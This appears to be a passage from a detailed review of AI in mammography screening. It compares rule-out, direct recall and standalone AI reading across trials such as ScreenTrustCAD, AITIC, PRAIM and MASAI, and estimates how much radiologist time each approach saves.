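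The Swedish MASAI trial used a rule between a warning and direct recall by AI. Sossavi and colleagues note that radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of AI scores unless they saw an obvious false positive. A person still looked at each exam.

The more cautious options take up radiologists' time. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated AI as one of two readers on 275,900 exams, with a radiologist settling disagreements. The share of exams that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, or about 900 more per 10,000 women, although the total human workload fell by 30% to 45%. Direct recall would avoid the extra arbitration, but every false alarm would go straight to the clinic that does further tests.

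### Why recall is harder to automate than rule-out

Because cancer is rare, software is more likely to be right when it calls an exam normal than when it calls one suspicious. In the invented cohort, where 60 of 10,000 women have a detectable cancer, only 0.6% of women recalled at random would have one.

Suppose the upper cut-off catches 30 of the 60 cancers and has a specificity of 98%, so it also flags 2% of the 9,940 healthy women, or about 199. Of the 229 women flagged, 13% have cancer. A stricter cut-off with a specificity of 99.5% would flag only 50 healthy women. If it caught 18 cancers, 26% of the flagged women would have cancer, but radiologists would have to find the other 42 cancers.

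A yield of 13% is not unusual for ordinary recall. In the invented cohort, the radiologists recall 300 women, of whom 48 (16%) have cancer. The yield was 10.6% in a Spanish programme without AI, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. In MASAI, it was 24.8% with ordinary double reading and 28.3% with AI support, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

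However, the comparison makes direct recall look better than it is, because the highest scores tend to go to cancers that radiologists also find. Suppose radiologists would have recalled 27 of the 30 women with cancer and 60 of the 199 healthy women. Direct recall then adds three cancers and 139 needless recalls, so only 2% of the additional recalls find a cancer. That is 46 needless recalls per extra cancer, which is still worthwhile if up to 111 are acceptable, the rate Fan and colleagues inferred for European double reading. But it would raise the programme's recall rate from 3% to 4.4%, and some clinics could not handle that many more women.

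In a Swedish study, human reviewers dismissed most of the exams that only the AI had flagged. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, which covered 55,581 women screened at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists and Lunit's Insight MMG, version 1.1.6, read each exam independently, and any exam flagged by at least one of the three went to a consensus meeting. The published totals imply that the AI flagged 1,898 exams that neither radiologist had flagged. The meeting recalled 87 of these women, and 19 had cancer. If the AI had recalled women directly, all 1,898 would have been called back, and the same 19 cancers would have been found, plus any that the meeting wrongly dismissed.

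*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reports similar figures from a site where AI served as an extra reader. Across two pilots and live use, the software flagged 2,606 exams for additional human review. The reviewers recalled 70 more women and found 24 more cancers. In both studies, about 1% of these flags led to a cancer diagnosis. The cut-offs were much lower than anyone would choose for direct recall, so a direct-recall design would raise fewer false alarms but also find fewer of these additional cancers.

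### An Australian simulation with AI at both ends

In 2024, researchers in the Australian state of Victoria published a simulation of decision referral that they called a "band-pass" design, after the electronic filter that lets only middle frequencies through. Their software, the BRAIx AI Reader version 3.0.7, recalled the women with the highest scores and cleared those with the lowest. Two radiologists read the exams in between, and a third settled disagreements.

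The test set held 149,105 exams of 92,839 women screened between 2016 and 2019. The team chose the cut-offs on a separate set of 49,796 exams, separately for each manufacturer's X-ray machines. They required sensitivity and specificity to be no worse than double reading's, within a margin, then took the pair of cut-offs with the highest Youden's J. The table compares this design with two others the team tested on the same exams.

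| Design | Change in cancers found | Change in needless recalls | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides at both ends | +25 | −779 | −81% |
| AI replaces one of the first two readers | +33 | −354 | −48% |
| One radiologist reads the lowest-scoring 90%, double reading for the rest | −35 | +425 | −46% |

With AI both clearing exams and recalling women by itself, sensitivity rose from 79.8% to 81.7% and specificity from 96.0% to 96.6%. The cut in readings implies that radiologists would have read about 19% of the exams and the software would have decided the other 81% alone, a larger share than in the Copenhagen simulation. The researchers estimated that reading and follow-up tests would cost 28% less.

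All the extra cancers come from directly recalling at least 25 women who later had an interval cancer. As with the European archives, the simulation assumes that further tests would have found all of these tumours. Several of the researchers are inventors on a patent for a model used in some versions of the software.

The main results assume that radiologists don't see the AI's output and make the same decisions as before. The team then let the simulated readers change their minds in some of the cases where they disagreed with the software. Suppose there are 100 disagreements, the AI is right in 60, and readers give way 20% of the time:

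- under neutral influence, they give way regardless of who is right, so they correct 12 errors and make eight new ones;
- under positive influence, they give way only when the AI is right, so they correct 12 errors and make none;
- under negative influence, they give way only when it is wrong, so they make eight new errors and correct none.

The team varied the share of changed decisions from zero to half. Positive influence improved both sensitivity and specificity in the band-pass design. Negative influence lowered sensitivity considerably, mainly through the third reader, while specificity stayed close to 96%. Neutral influence moved the results towards those of the software working alone. These results show a range of possible outcomes but don't predict which is likely. The simulation also didn't account for any change in how radiologists read once cancer becomes more common among their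 exams.

### ScreenTrustCAD's AI-only result

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the AI read every exam, so Dembrower and colleagues could calculate what different combinations of these readers would have found among the same women.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams flagged | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 |
| Women recalled after consensus | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 |
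| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 15% | 17% | 29% |

AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04) and led to 47% fewer recalls. This met the study's test of non-inferiority, but the test allowed for up to 15% fewer cancers found, or about 37 of the 250. Dembrower and colleagues based that margin on the difference in sensitivity between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists.

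In the study, the software never made the final decision alone. If the AI gave a woman a normal result, two radiologists still read her exam and could send it to consensus. If the AI flagged her exam, radiologists at the consensus meeting decided whether to recall her. The "AI alone" column therefore gives results for AI as the only initial reader, with radiologists making the final decision on every flagged exam. They decided against recall for 2,301 of the 3,162 exams the AI flagged. Without the consensus meeting, the AI would have recalled 5.7% of all women, almost twice as many as double reading did.

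Although the totals were nearly equal, the AI and the radiologists found partly different cancers. Together they found 269. The AI missed 23 that the radiologists had flagged and found 19 that they had not. Switching to AI alone would have left about one in eleven of the women diagnosed by double reading without a diagnosis.

A real AI-only programme could give different results because its consensus meeting would have less information. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists at the meeting knew whether their colleagues had flagged an exam. Dembrower and colleagues believe this made the radiologists more likely to dismiss exams that only the AI had flagged, so the study may underestimate how many cancers AI can find. But this knowledge may also have helped them dismiss false alarms. Without it, the meeting might recall more than the 861 women in the table.

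The AI also read only the images. Dembrower and colleagues write that with AI-only reading, a person or another system would have to take account of earlier mammograms, symptoms and previous cancer. Swedish screening counts a cancer as screen-detected if the woman reports a new lump at her appointment, and software that analyzes only the mammogram would lack that information.

The paired design cannot compare interval cancers between the strategies, because the same women underwent every strategy. The results come from one hospital that used one manufacturer's machines, and the study excluded women with breast implants. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs.

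### Standalone accuracy elsewhere

Results from other large archives are less favourable. In the Australian test set, the BRAIx software alone had a sensitivity of 75.0%, compared with 66.3% for the average radiologist and 79.8% for double reading, at about the same specificity. It outperformed 74 of 81 individual radiologists on sensitivity, specificity or both when the team chose a suitable cut-off for each comparison. Used alone, it would have missed about 60 cancers that the full programme found. However, it did better than double reading for women attending for the first time. Radiologists have no earlier mammograms of these women for comparison, so they lose one of their advantages.

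A Danish study from 2023, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, set the AI's cut-off to match the first reader's sensitivity. The AI and the first reader each flagged 1,301 of 2,041 cancers, while double reading found 1,509. The AI flagged 1,162 screen-detected cancers and 139 interval cancers, while the first reader flagged 1,262 screen-detected cancers and 39 interval cancers. The AI therefore equals the first reader only if recalling the 139 women with interval cancers would have led doctors to the cancer.

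Tomosynthesis has not yet brought AI alone up to the level of double reading. Dahlblom and colleagues report that AI in the Malmö trial had an AUC of 0.90 on tomosynthesis and 0.88 on ordinary mammograms of the same women, although radiologists found far more cancers with tomosynthesis. They suggest that the software was not yet using all the extra information, perhaps because it was trained on fewer tomosynthesis images.

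*Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes an American comparison of AI with radiologists on both kinds of image. AI had a negative predictive value close to the radiologists' but much higher recall rates and more false positives. Because cancer is so rare, the similar negative predictive values are weak evidence that AI is as accurate as radiologists, but the extra recalls would be a serious problem for standalone use.

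### What would a new site get?

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of standalone AI, covering about 1.2 million exams. The average AUC was 0.890 (95% confidence interval 0.858 to 0.915). The 95% prediction interval was much wider, from 0.731 to 0.960.

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average over many sites. The prediction interval describes where the result at one new site is likely to fall, so it also includes the differences between sites. The calculation uses ln[AUC / (1 − AUC)], which turns an AUC of 0.890 into 2.09. On this scale, the variance between studies is 0.233, and the published confidence interval implies a variance of about 0.018 for the average itself. The prediction interval is therefore

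2.09 ± 2.18 × √(0.233 + 0.018)

or 1.00 to 3.18, which converts back to an AUC of 0.73 to 0.96. Almost all of the width comes from differences between studies. Adding more studies would pin down the average more precisely but would barely narrow the range for a new site.

A simple model illustrates this range for the 10,000 invented women. In it, the scores of healthy women and of women with cancer follow two bell curves of equal width, and the programme sets the cut-off at a specificity of 96%. The software then flags about 400 healthy women in every case, but the number of cancers it finds varies greatly.

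| AUC at the new site | Cancers found, of 60 |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | 11 |
| 0.89 | 30 |
| 0.96 | 46 |

The model underestimates the performance of some products. It predicts a sensitivity of 64% for the Australian software at this specificity, but the actual figure was 75%. Even so, a programme at the bottom of the range could not use the software alone, while one at the top might consider it.

The prediction interval also reflects differences between products, versions and countries. A programme that knows which product it will buy, and has seen good results from similar sites, can reasonably expect a narrower range. Results from four European cohorts were closely similar, with a pooled AUC of 0.928. Ciurescu and colleagues warn against attributing this to geography, because the European studies also differed from the others in software and study design.

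They found no sign that accuracy improved between 2019 and 2025. But each study tested different women, so software updates may still have improved accuracy. In the Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions on the same exams, the newer version was clearly better at finding screen-detected cancers.

Software that ranks exams well can still fail at a new site if its cut-off doesn't suit that site. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British programme in which the vendor's preset cut-off gave a recall rate of 48.3%, so standalone AI without a consensus meeting would have recalled nearly half of the women. Local calibration reduced the rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment.

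Pooling the nine studies that reported enough detail gives a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. At that specificity, about 755 of every 10,000 women would be recalled needlessly, compared with 252 in the invented cohort. Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of these estimates as very low, mainly because the studies chose their cut-offs so differently. They conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist.

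False alarms are also the main cost of standalone AI. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) modelled 10,000 women invited every two years from age 50 to 69. Compared with double reading, standalone AI found 372 cancers instead of 343 but raised 4,097 false alarms instead of 1,761. Standalone AI cost SGD 1.35 million more, or about SGD 18,700 for each additional year of life in full health, well below the usual Singaporean limit of SGD 50,000. Replacing only one of the two radiologists with AI improved health and saved money.

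The model's assumed sensitivity is 69.1% for double reading and 80.5% for AI alone, whereas double reading was more sensitive in the Australian results. Its description of standalone AI is also inconsistent, because the methods section includes no human readers but the results section includes arbitration by a radiologist. The model is therefore weak evidence that standalone AI would be worth the money.

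### Should AI take over whole tasks instead of assisting?

In 2025, the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that AI should take over whole tasks in radiology instead of assisting people with theirs, an approach known as role separation. Rule-out, direct recall and standalone AI all separate roles, while warnings and marks on the image are forms of assistance.

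The case for separation is that people often use advice badly. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD that shows how the consensus meetings treated flags from different readers.

| Who flagged the exam | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
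| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The meetings recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged the exam as when only the AI had, although cancer was over six times as common among the women recalled because of the AI. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists trusted each other more than the software. They also say that the exams flagged only by the AI may have shown less obvious signs.

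The difference in yield partly reflects this selection. If the meetings recalled only the most convincing of the AI's flags, a high share of those women would have cancer. Among all flagged exams, about 1.0% of those flagged only by AI led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.5% of those flagged by one radiologist, so the difference was about twofold rather than sixfold. The planned follow-up of interval cancers should show whether the meetings dismissed women who had cancer.

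People can also follow AI advice too readily. The experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* found behaviour consistent with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Its researchers advised vendors to focus on avoiding false negatives, because readers may dismiss a false alarm. If an AI closes some exams on its own and radiologists read the rest without seeing its scores, it cannot sway them in either direction.

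One reply is that assistance can work well. Ciurescu and colleagues report that in MASAI, where radiologists with AI support read every exam, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. The AI score also determined how many radiologists read each exam, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of assistance, but it shows that such a design can find more cancers with much less work.

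In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 15 more cancers than AI alone, because the AI and the radiologists missed different cancers. If each exam is read only by AI or only by radiologists, neither can catch cancers the other misses. That loss is small for the exams with the lowest AI scores, where radiologists would add almost nothing, so dividing exams this way is easier to defend for those exams than for the whole caseload.

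Role separation can also affect radiologists' skills. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* lists deskilling among the possible effects of AI, with trainees especially vulnerable. A trainee who rarely sees a normal mammogram may find it harder to recognise an abnormal one, and a programme that relied on standalone AI would have few experienced readers to take over if the software failed.

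The Australian data suggest dividing the work by reading stage rather than by exam score. The software did better than the average first or second reader but worse than the average third reader, who sees the earlier readers' decisions and settles the disputed exams. Consensus meetings in Stockholm also improved on the AI's selections. Cancer was found in 8% of the exams AI flagged, but in 29% of those the meetings then recalled. AI may be ready to do much of the initial reading before it is ready to decide which women to recall.

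## What has been found in live screening programmes?

In live screening, unlike in an archive study, doctors can examine the women whom only the software would have recalled. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, Spain, did this in AITIC, the first prospective trial of rule-out. They published the results in March 2026 as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. AITIC is the closest anyone has come to testing rule-out in practice, although two radiologists still read every exam.

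### Two strategies for 31,301 exams

The trial ran in Córdoba's public screening programme from March 2022 to January 2024. It covered 31,301 women aged 50 to 71, of whom 17,333 had ordinary mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. Women with breast implants or symptoms could not take part.

Each exam went through two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it independently without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara 1.7 scored it from 1 to 10. Exams that scored 7 or lower received no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba's trial registration, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, mentions no consensus step in the standard strategy, so one radiologist's flag was presumably enough for a recall.

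The results below come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a detailed summary of the paper. The numbers of women recalled are calculated from the other figures.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams closed by AI | None | 19,917 (63.6%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
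| Women recalled | About 1,500 (4.8%) | About 1,720 (5.5%) |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI closed fewer exams than expected. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes scores of 1 to 7 as covering about 70% of exams, and a 2021 archive study from the same hospital had predicted a saving of more than 70%. The shortfall of about six percentage points left radiologists about 2,000 more exams to read, so a programme should not plan staffing around a developer's nominal figure.

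### Did the recall rate stay within the trial's limit?

Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested whether the AI strategy was non-inferior to standard reading, with a relative margin of 5%. It met this margin for cancer detection, with a detection rate 15.2% higher than standard reading (95% interval 6.6% to 24.4%).

Recall did not meet the non-inferiority criterion. It was 14.8% higher (9.0% to 20.6%), according to the paper's abstract, which the French National Cancer Institute has reprinted. The margin allowed recall to rise from 4.8% to about 5.0%, and even a 9.0% increase, the lower end of the interval, would put it well above that limit. AuntMinnie incorrectly reported that recall was non-inferior.

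The registration lists recall as a main outcome but gives neither a margin nor a result, so it can't settle the question. The abstract gives the trial's number as NCT04849776, but the Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba registered it as NCT04949776.

The failed test is a smaller problem than it sounds. The AI strategy recalled about 190 more healthy women and found 30 more cancers, or six to seven needless recalls per extra cancer. Under Fan and colleagues' estimate for European double reading, up to 111 needless recalls per extra cancer would be justified. A clinic with no spare capacity would still struggle with seven more recalls per 1,000 women.

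The type of cancer found is a better reason for caution. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers (16 extra cases) and 35% more in situ cancers (14 extra cases). A higher proportion of the cancers it found were small, low-grade tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some of the extra diagnoses may therefore be overdiagnosis.

### Where the extra cancers came from

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. The AI had closed the exams for 11 of those 24 cancers, which makes it possible to separate the effect of closing exams from the effect of AI-supported reading.

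| | Exams | Cancers found by standard reading | Cancers found by the AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed exams | 19,917 | 11 | 0 |
| Referred exams | 11,384 | 187 | 228 |
| All exams | 31,301 | 198 | 228 |

AI rule-out missed 11 of the cancers found by standard reading, or 5.6% (95% interval about 3% to 10%). The gain of 41 cancers came entirely from the referred exams, which one pair of radiologists read with AI support and the other pair without. AITIC therefore compared rule-out plus AI-supported reading with a programme that used neither.

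A fairer test of rule-out would compare the package with AI-supported double reading of every exam. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes the Córdoba unit's use of that approach from March 2021 to March 2022. If radiologists with AI support had also read the closed exams, they might have found all 11 missing cancers, bringing the total to 239, or they might have overlooked some because the low scores reassured them. On this comparison, rule-out saved 39,834 readings and missed up to 11 cancers, or more if AI support would have revealed others among the closed exams.

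ScreenPoint Medical, the software's developer, presents the figures more favourably. Its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 54 cancers missed without the software with 11 missed with it. The second figure leaves out 13 cancers in referred exams, which two radiologists read with AI support without recalling the women. Including them gives a like-for-like comparison of 54 with 24, which still favours the AI strategy.

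ScreenPoint Medical adds that 91% of the missed cancers had been flagged by only one of the two standard readers, which fits 10 of the 11 cancers in the exams closed without a human reader. If AITIC had kept one radiologist on each low-score exam, as MASAI did, the average reader would have found about six of the 11, but the saving in readings would have halved, from 63.6% to 31.8%.

The 54 cancers found only by the AI strategy are firmer evidence than the gains in archive simulations, because doctors examined these women and confirmed the diagnosis. But for the closed exams, AITIC was much like an archive study, because two radiologists read all 19,917 of them in the standard strategy. The 11 women with a cancer were therefore still diagnosed, and nobody depended on AI alone.

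For the same reason, the trial cannot compare the two strategies on interval cancers. Every woman had the benefit of both, so a later interval cancer counts against both. Longer follow-up could show how many women with closed exams developed one, but the standard readers would have missed all of these cancers too.

### Why were nine of the eleven in tomosynthesis?

Results differ greatly between the two kinds of image, which the overall averages do not show. Most figures below are approximate because they are calculated from published percentages.

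| | Ordinary mammograms | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Exams closed | About 10,760 (62.1%) | About 9,150 (65.5%) |
| Cancers lost among closed exams | 2 | 9 |
| Cancers lost per 10,000 closed exams | 1.9 | 9.8 |
| Net change in cancers found | About +28 | About +2 |
| Net change in women recalled | About +225 | Almost none |

In the results covered by Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, only the reduction in readings was consistent across ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis, although the article calls the results consistent. Almost all of the extra cancers and extra recalls came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, AI-supported reading of the referred exams found just enough additional cancers to make up for the nine in exams that the AI had closed.

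If the AI had been equally safe on both kinds of image, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, but eleven cancers are too few to say how large the true difference is. One possible cause is the software, as Dahlblom and colleagues had suspected that the Transpara version in their Malmö study, also 1.7, did not use all the information in tomosynthesis. Radiologists also find subtler tumours with tomosynthesis, so closing an exam without a radiologist's reading risks missing more cancers that a radiologist would have found.

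The difference affects whether rule-out is worthwhile. Combining the estimates of Fan and colleagues and Vejborg suggests that rule-out must save roughly 3,300 to 5,600 readings to justify one lost cancer. In AITIC, closing ordinary mammograms saved about 10,800 readings per cancer lost, well above that range. Closing tomosynthesis exams saved about 2,000. Because these exams take longer to read, that equals perhaps 2,800 to 3,600 ordinary readings, which is borderline at best. Both figures slightly understate the benefit because they leave out the needless recalls that closing exams avoids.

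The software has also improved since the trial. In Larsen and colleagues' Norwegian comparison, version 2.1 missed about two thirds fewer screen-detected cancers than version 1.7 at the same cut-off, so AITIC's 5.6% is probably too pessimistic for current software on ordinary mammograms. For tomosynthesis, the results of the Bergen simulation with version 2.1 also look better than AITIC's, but the simulation included few cancers and nobody has repeated it in live screening.

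AITIC took place in one hospital district. All the women had their exams on machines from one manufacturer, Hologic, according to a later copy of the registration, Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*. The trial was open-label, and radiologists who knew that a second pair would read the same exam may have read differently from usual.

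### What German radiologists found in exams tagged as normal

The German PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, provides a much larger count. Vara's software scored every exam at the 12 sites, even when both radiologists used their ordinary viewing program. It classed 262,055 of 461,818 exams (56.7%) as normal, and radiologists still read all of these.

| Exams the AI classed as normal | AI viewer used by at least one reader | AI viewer not used | Total |
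|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 154,891 | 107,164 | 262,055 |
| Sent to consensus | 8,032 | 5,454 | 13,486 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 | 3,067 |
| Women who had a biopsy | 82 | 86 | 168 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Cancers per 10,000 exams | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Closing all of these exams would have missed 45 of the 2,881 cancers found in the study, or 1.6%. It would also have avoided 3,022 needless recalls and more than half a million readings. The rate of 1.7 missed cancers per 10,000 closed exams is close to AITIC's 1.9 for ordinary mammograms, the only kind of image used for initial screening in Germany. Two products in two countries therefore gave similar results, although AITIC's figure is based on two cancers.

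One of the 45 women had a 9 mm invasive tumour of intermediate grade that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The tumour appeared as a mass in one view. The software classed her exam as normal, but both radiologists overruled it and judged the mass suspicious.

Radiologists found cancer in a smaller share of the exams classed as normal when at least one of them used the AI viewer. They may have looked less carefully at exams already tagged "normal". Their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged exams and 30 seconds for exams without a tag or warning. But they sent tagged exams to consensus about as often as colleagues without the viewer did, and recalled slightly more of the women, so carelessness is not the obvious explanation. The difference in cancer detection is also only just larger than chance would usually produce. If the tag did make radiologists less attentive, careful reading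 would have found more than the 20 cancers in that group.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if radiologists in the AI group had left the tagged exams unread. The rates below are per 1,000 women, after statistical adjustment.

| | Double reading without AI | AI-supported reading | AI-supported reading, tagged exams unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
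| Exams sent to consensus | 111.1 | 112.7 | 89.5 |
| Women recalled | 38.3 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| Women with a biopsy | 9.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 |

Leaving the tagged exams unread still gave a detection rate 16.7% higher than ordinary double reading (95% interval 4.9% to 29.9%), compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every exam. As in AITIC, the gain came from AI-supported reading. Unlike AITIC, PRAIM also allows an estimate of the effect of leaving tagged exams unread in a programme that already uses AI support. Comparing the last two columns shows that detection hardly changes and recall falls by about 13%.

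The safety net accounts for much of the gain. In the AI group, 204 women received a cancer diagnosis after a radiologist accepted a warning, compared with 20 whose cancers were in tagged exams. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That is probably too strong, because for more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, and the other could have found some of the cancers unaided.

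### How far can the German estimate be trusted?

Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing. Some read all the exams tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. Exams with cancer therefore tended to fall into the group read without AI.

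This bias was severe enough that Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. In an example they published, radiologists use the AI viewer for 66.8% of one kind of exam and 61.7% of the other, which alone creates a false difference of 13.6% in the detection rate. They corrected for the bias by giving more weight to exams that were about equally likely to fall into either group, given the AI's classification and the pair of radiologists. When they tested this method on a placebo with no real effect, the average difference was 0.8%.

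The 17.6% gain depends on the correction, though the correction seems sound. The count of 45 cancers among exams classed as normal doesn't depend on it, because the count includes both groups. This makes the count the most reliable result in the study for judging rule-out.

Eisemann and colleagues counted only cancers that radiologists found, with a minimum follow-up of 200 days. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will appear only in the interval-cancer data, which the team expected after two to three years. Vara funded the study and took part in its design and interpretation. The company also updated the software ten times during the study, from version 1.0.5 to 2.6.2, so the results come from several versions.

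### Interval cancers in MASAI

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the ratio as 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The result met the trial's 20% non-inferiority margin, but the widely quoted 12% reduction could be due to chance. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, with no difference in specificity. At least one radiologist read every exam, so the trial supports using one reader instead of two for low-risk exams, but not using AI alone.

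Further analyses of MASAI may help assess rule-out. Allegretto reports that Kristina Lång's team is running the trial's AI software on the control group's exams, which two radiologists read without AI, and reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening. Together, these analyses could show how many cancers unaided double reading finds among low-score exams, and how many visible ones it misses.

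### Does any programme leave exams unread?

As of November 2026, none of the widely reported trials and programmes leaves exams unread by a radiologist. Smaller, less publicised projects may do so, for example in the Nordic countries. Vara's European certificate of September 2026 covers software that closes exams without a radiologist, but the company's announcement did not report results from screening. In March 2026, ScreenPoint Medical stated that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covered rule-out with Transpara.

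Britain's largest trial, EDITH, tests a more cautious change. It began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it aims to find out whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two, and a specialist will still see every scan. Even a clear success would therefore remove only the second reader. In one arm, the AI grades the images before specialists read them, and in another it checks them afterwards (unwire.hk, *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗*, 2026).

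In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) assessed 17 ways of using AI, each with at least one human reader, on the exams of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. In one, the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that no recall was needed. This would have cut readings by 37% without missing any cancer that double reading had found. The researchers calculated these results from parallel readings, as in AITIC. They tested only designs in which AI supports human decisions, because women and screening staff had said they preferred that.

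BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* lists another large trial, which is randomised, has a planned 400,000 participants and started in October 2025. Radiologists in the AI group see a one-page AI report when they open an exam, then still interpret the images themselves. In the Basque Country, Muñoz de la Parte, López Mintegi and colleagues, in *Validación y calibración de un sistema de inteligencia artificial para el cribado*, planned to keep human readers because they understood European law to forbid AI as the sole reader.

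Elías-Cabot and colleagues also want further safeguards before a programme stops reading low-score exams, namely automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software.

A trial that actually left low-score exams unread would have to be very large. To isolate the effect, both groups would need AI-supported reading, with the low-score exams left unread in only one. AITIC's 11 lost cancers amount to 3.5 per 10,000 women screened. If all of them were diagnosed before the next invitation, they would raise MASAI's control rate of 17.6 interval cancers per 10,000 by a fifth, which equals MASAI's non-inferiority margin. If leaving exams unread made no difference to interval cancers, each group would need about 470 interval cancers for an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below 20%. At MASAI's control rate, that means about 270,000 women per group, or 540,000 in total,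 which is fewer than EDITH will recruit.

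## How much radiologist time is saved, and how well are the remaining mammograms read?

AITIC and PRAIM counted the readings that rule-out would remove, but those are mostly quick readings. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged normal and 67 seconds on all others. Exams suspicious enough to trigger the safety net took a median of 99 seconds, about six times the median for exams tagged normal. The PRAIM counts also imply that radiologists sent 5% of exams tagged normal to consensus, compared with 20% of untagged exams.

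Part of the gap in reading time may come from the tag, because radiologists could see it before they opened the exam. But a Singaporean experiment, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, found a smaller gap without any tag. Consultants working without AI spent 73 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 88 seconds on those with cancer.

### Timing the Norwegian readers

In their 2026 study of reading time, Hovda and colleagues used the database of BreastScreen Norway, which times each reading from when the radiologist opens a woman's record until the radiologist enters a score. For 2024, it held times for 441,276 readings at 15 of the 16 breast centres. The longest was 4 hours and 47 minutes. The researchers dropped readings of more than ten minutes, assuming that the radiologist had been interrupted or had forgotten to log out. These were only 0.6% of the total,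 but dropping them lowered the mean from 48 to 41 seconds. The median was 25 seconds.

The workload estimate used a full minute per reading, 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time per consensus discussion and an hour per recalled woman, to avoid understating the work. With a working year of 1,260 hours, reading took 6.5 working years across the country, consensus 2.9 and examining recalled women 6.2. Together, these tasks filled about 22% of the 70.7 radiologist positions at the centres, which also examine women with symptoms.

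Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI would save 3.3 working years, or about 4.5% of the radiologists' total work. At the measured mean reading time of 41 seconds, it would save only about 2.2 years. Hovda and colleagues did not estimate the time saved by any other strategy or break reading times down by AI score, so an estimate for rule-out has to use the German reading times.

### Turning 60% fewer readings into hours

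Double reading 10,000 exams takes 20,000 readings. If software closes 6,000 of those exams, radiologists do 12,000 fewer readings, which saves 130 hours at 39 seconds each. The remaining 8,000 readings take 149 hours at 67 seconds each. Total reading time falls from 279 hours to 149, or by 47%, while the number of readings falls by 60%, because the exams that the software closes are quicker to read.

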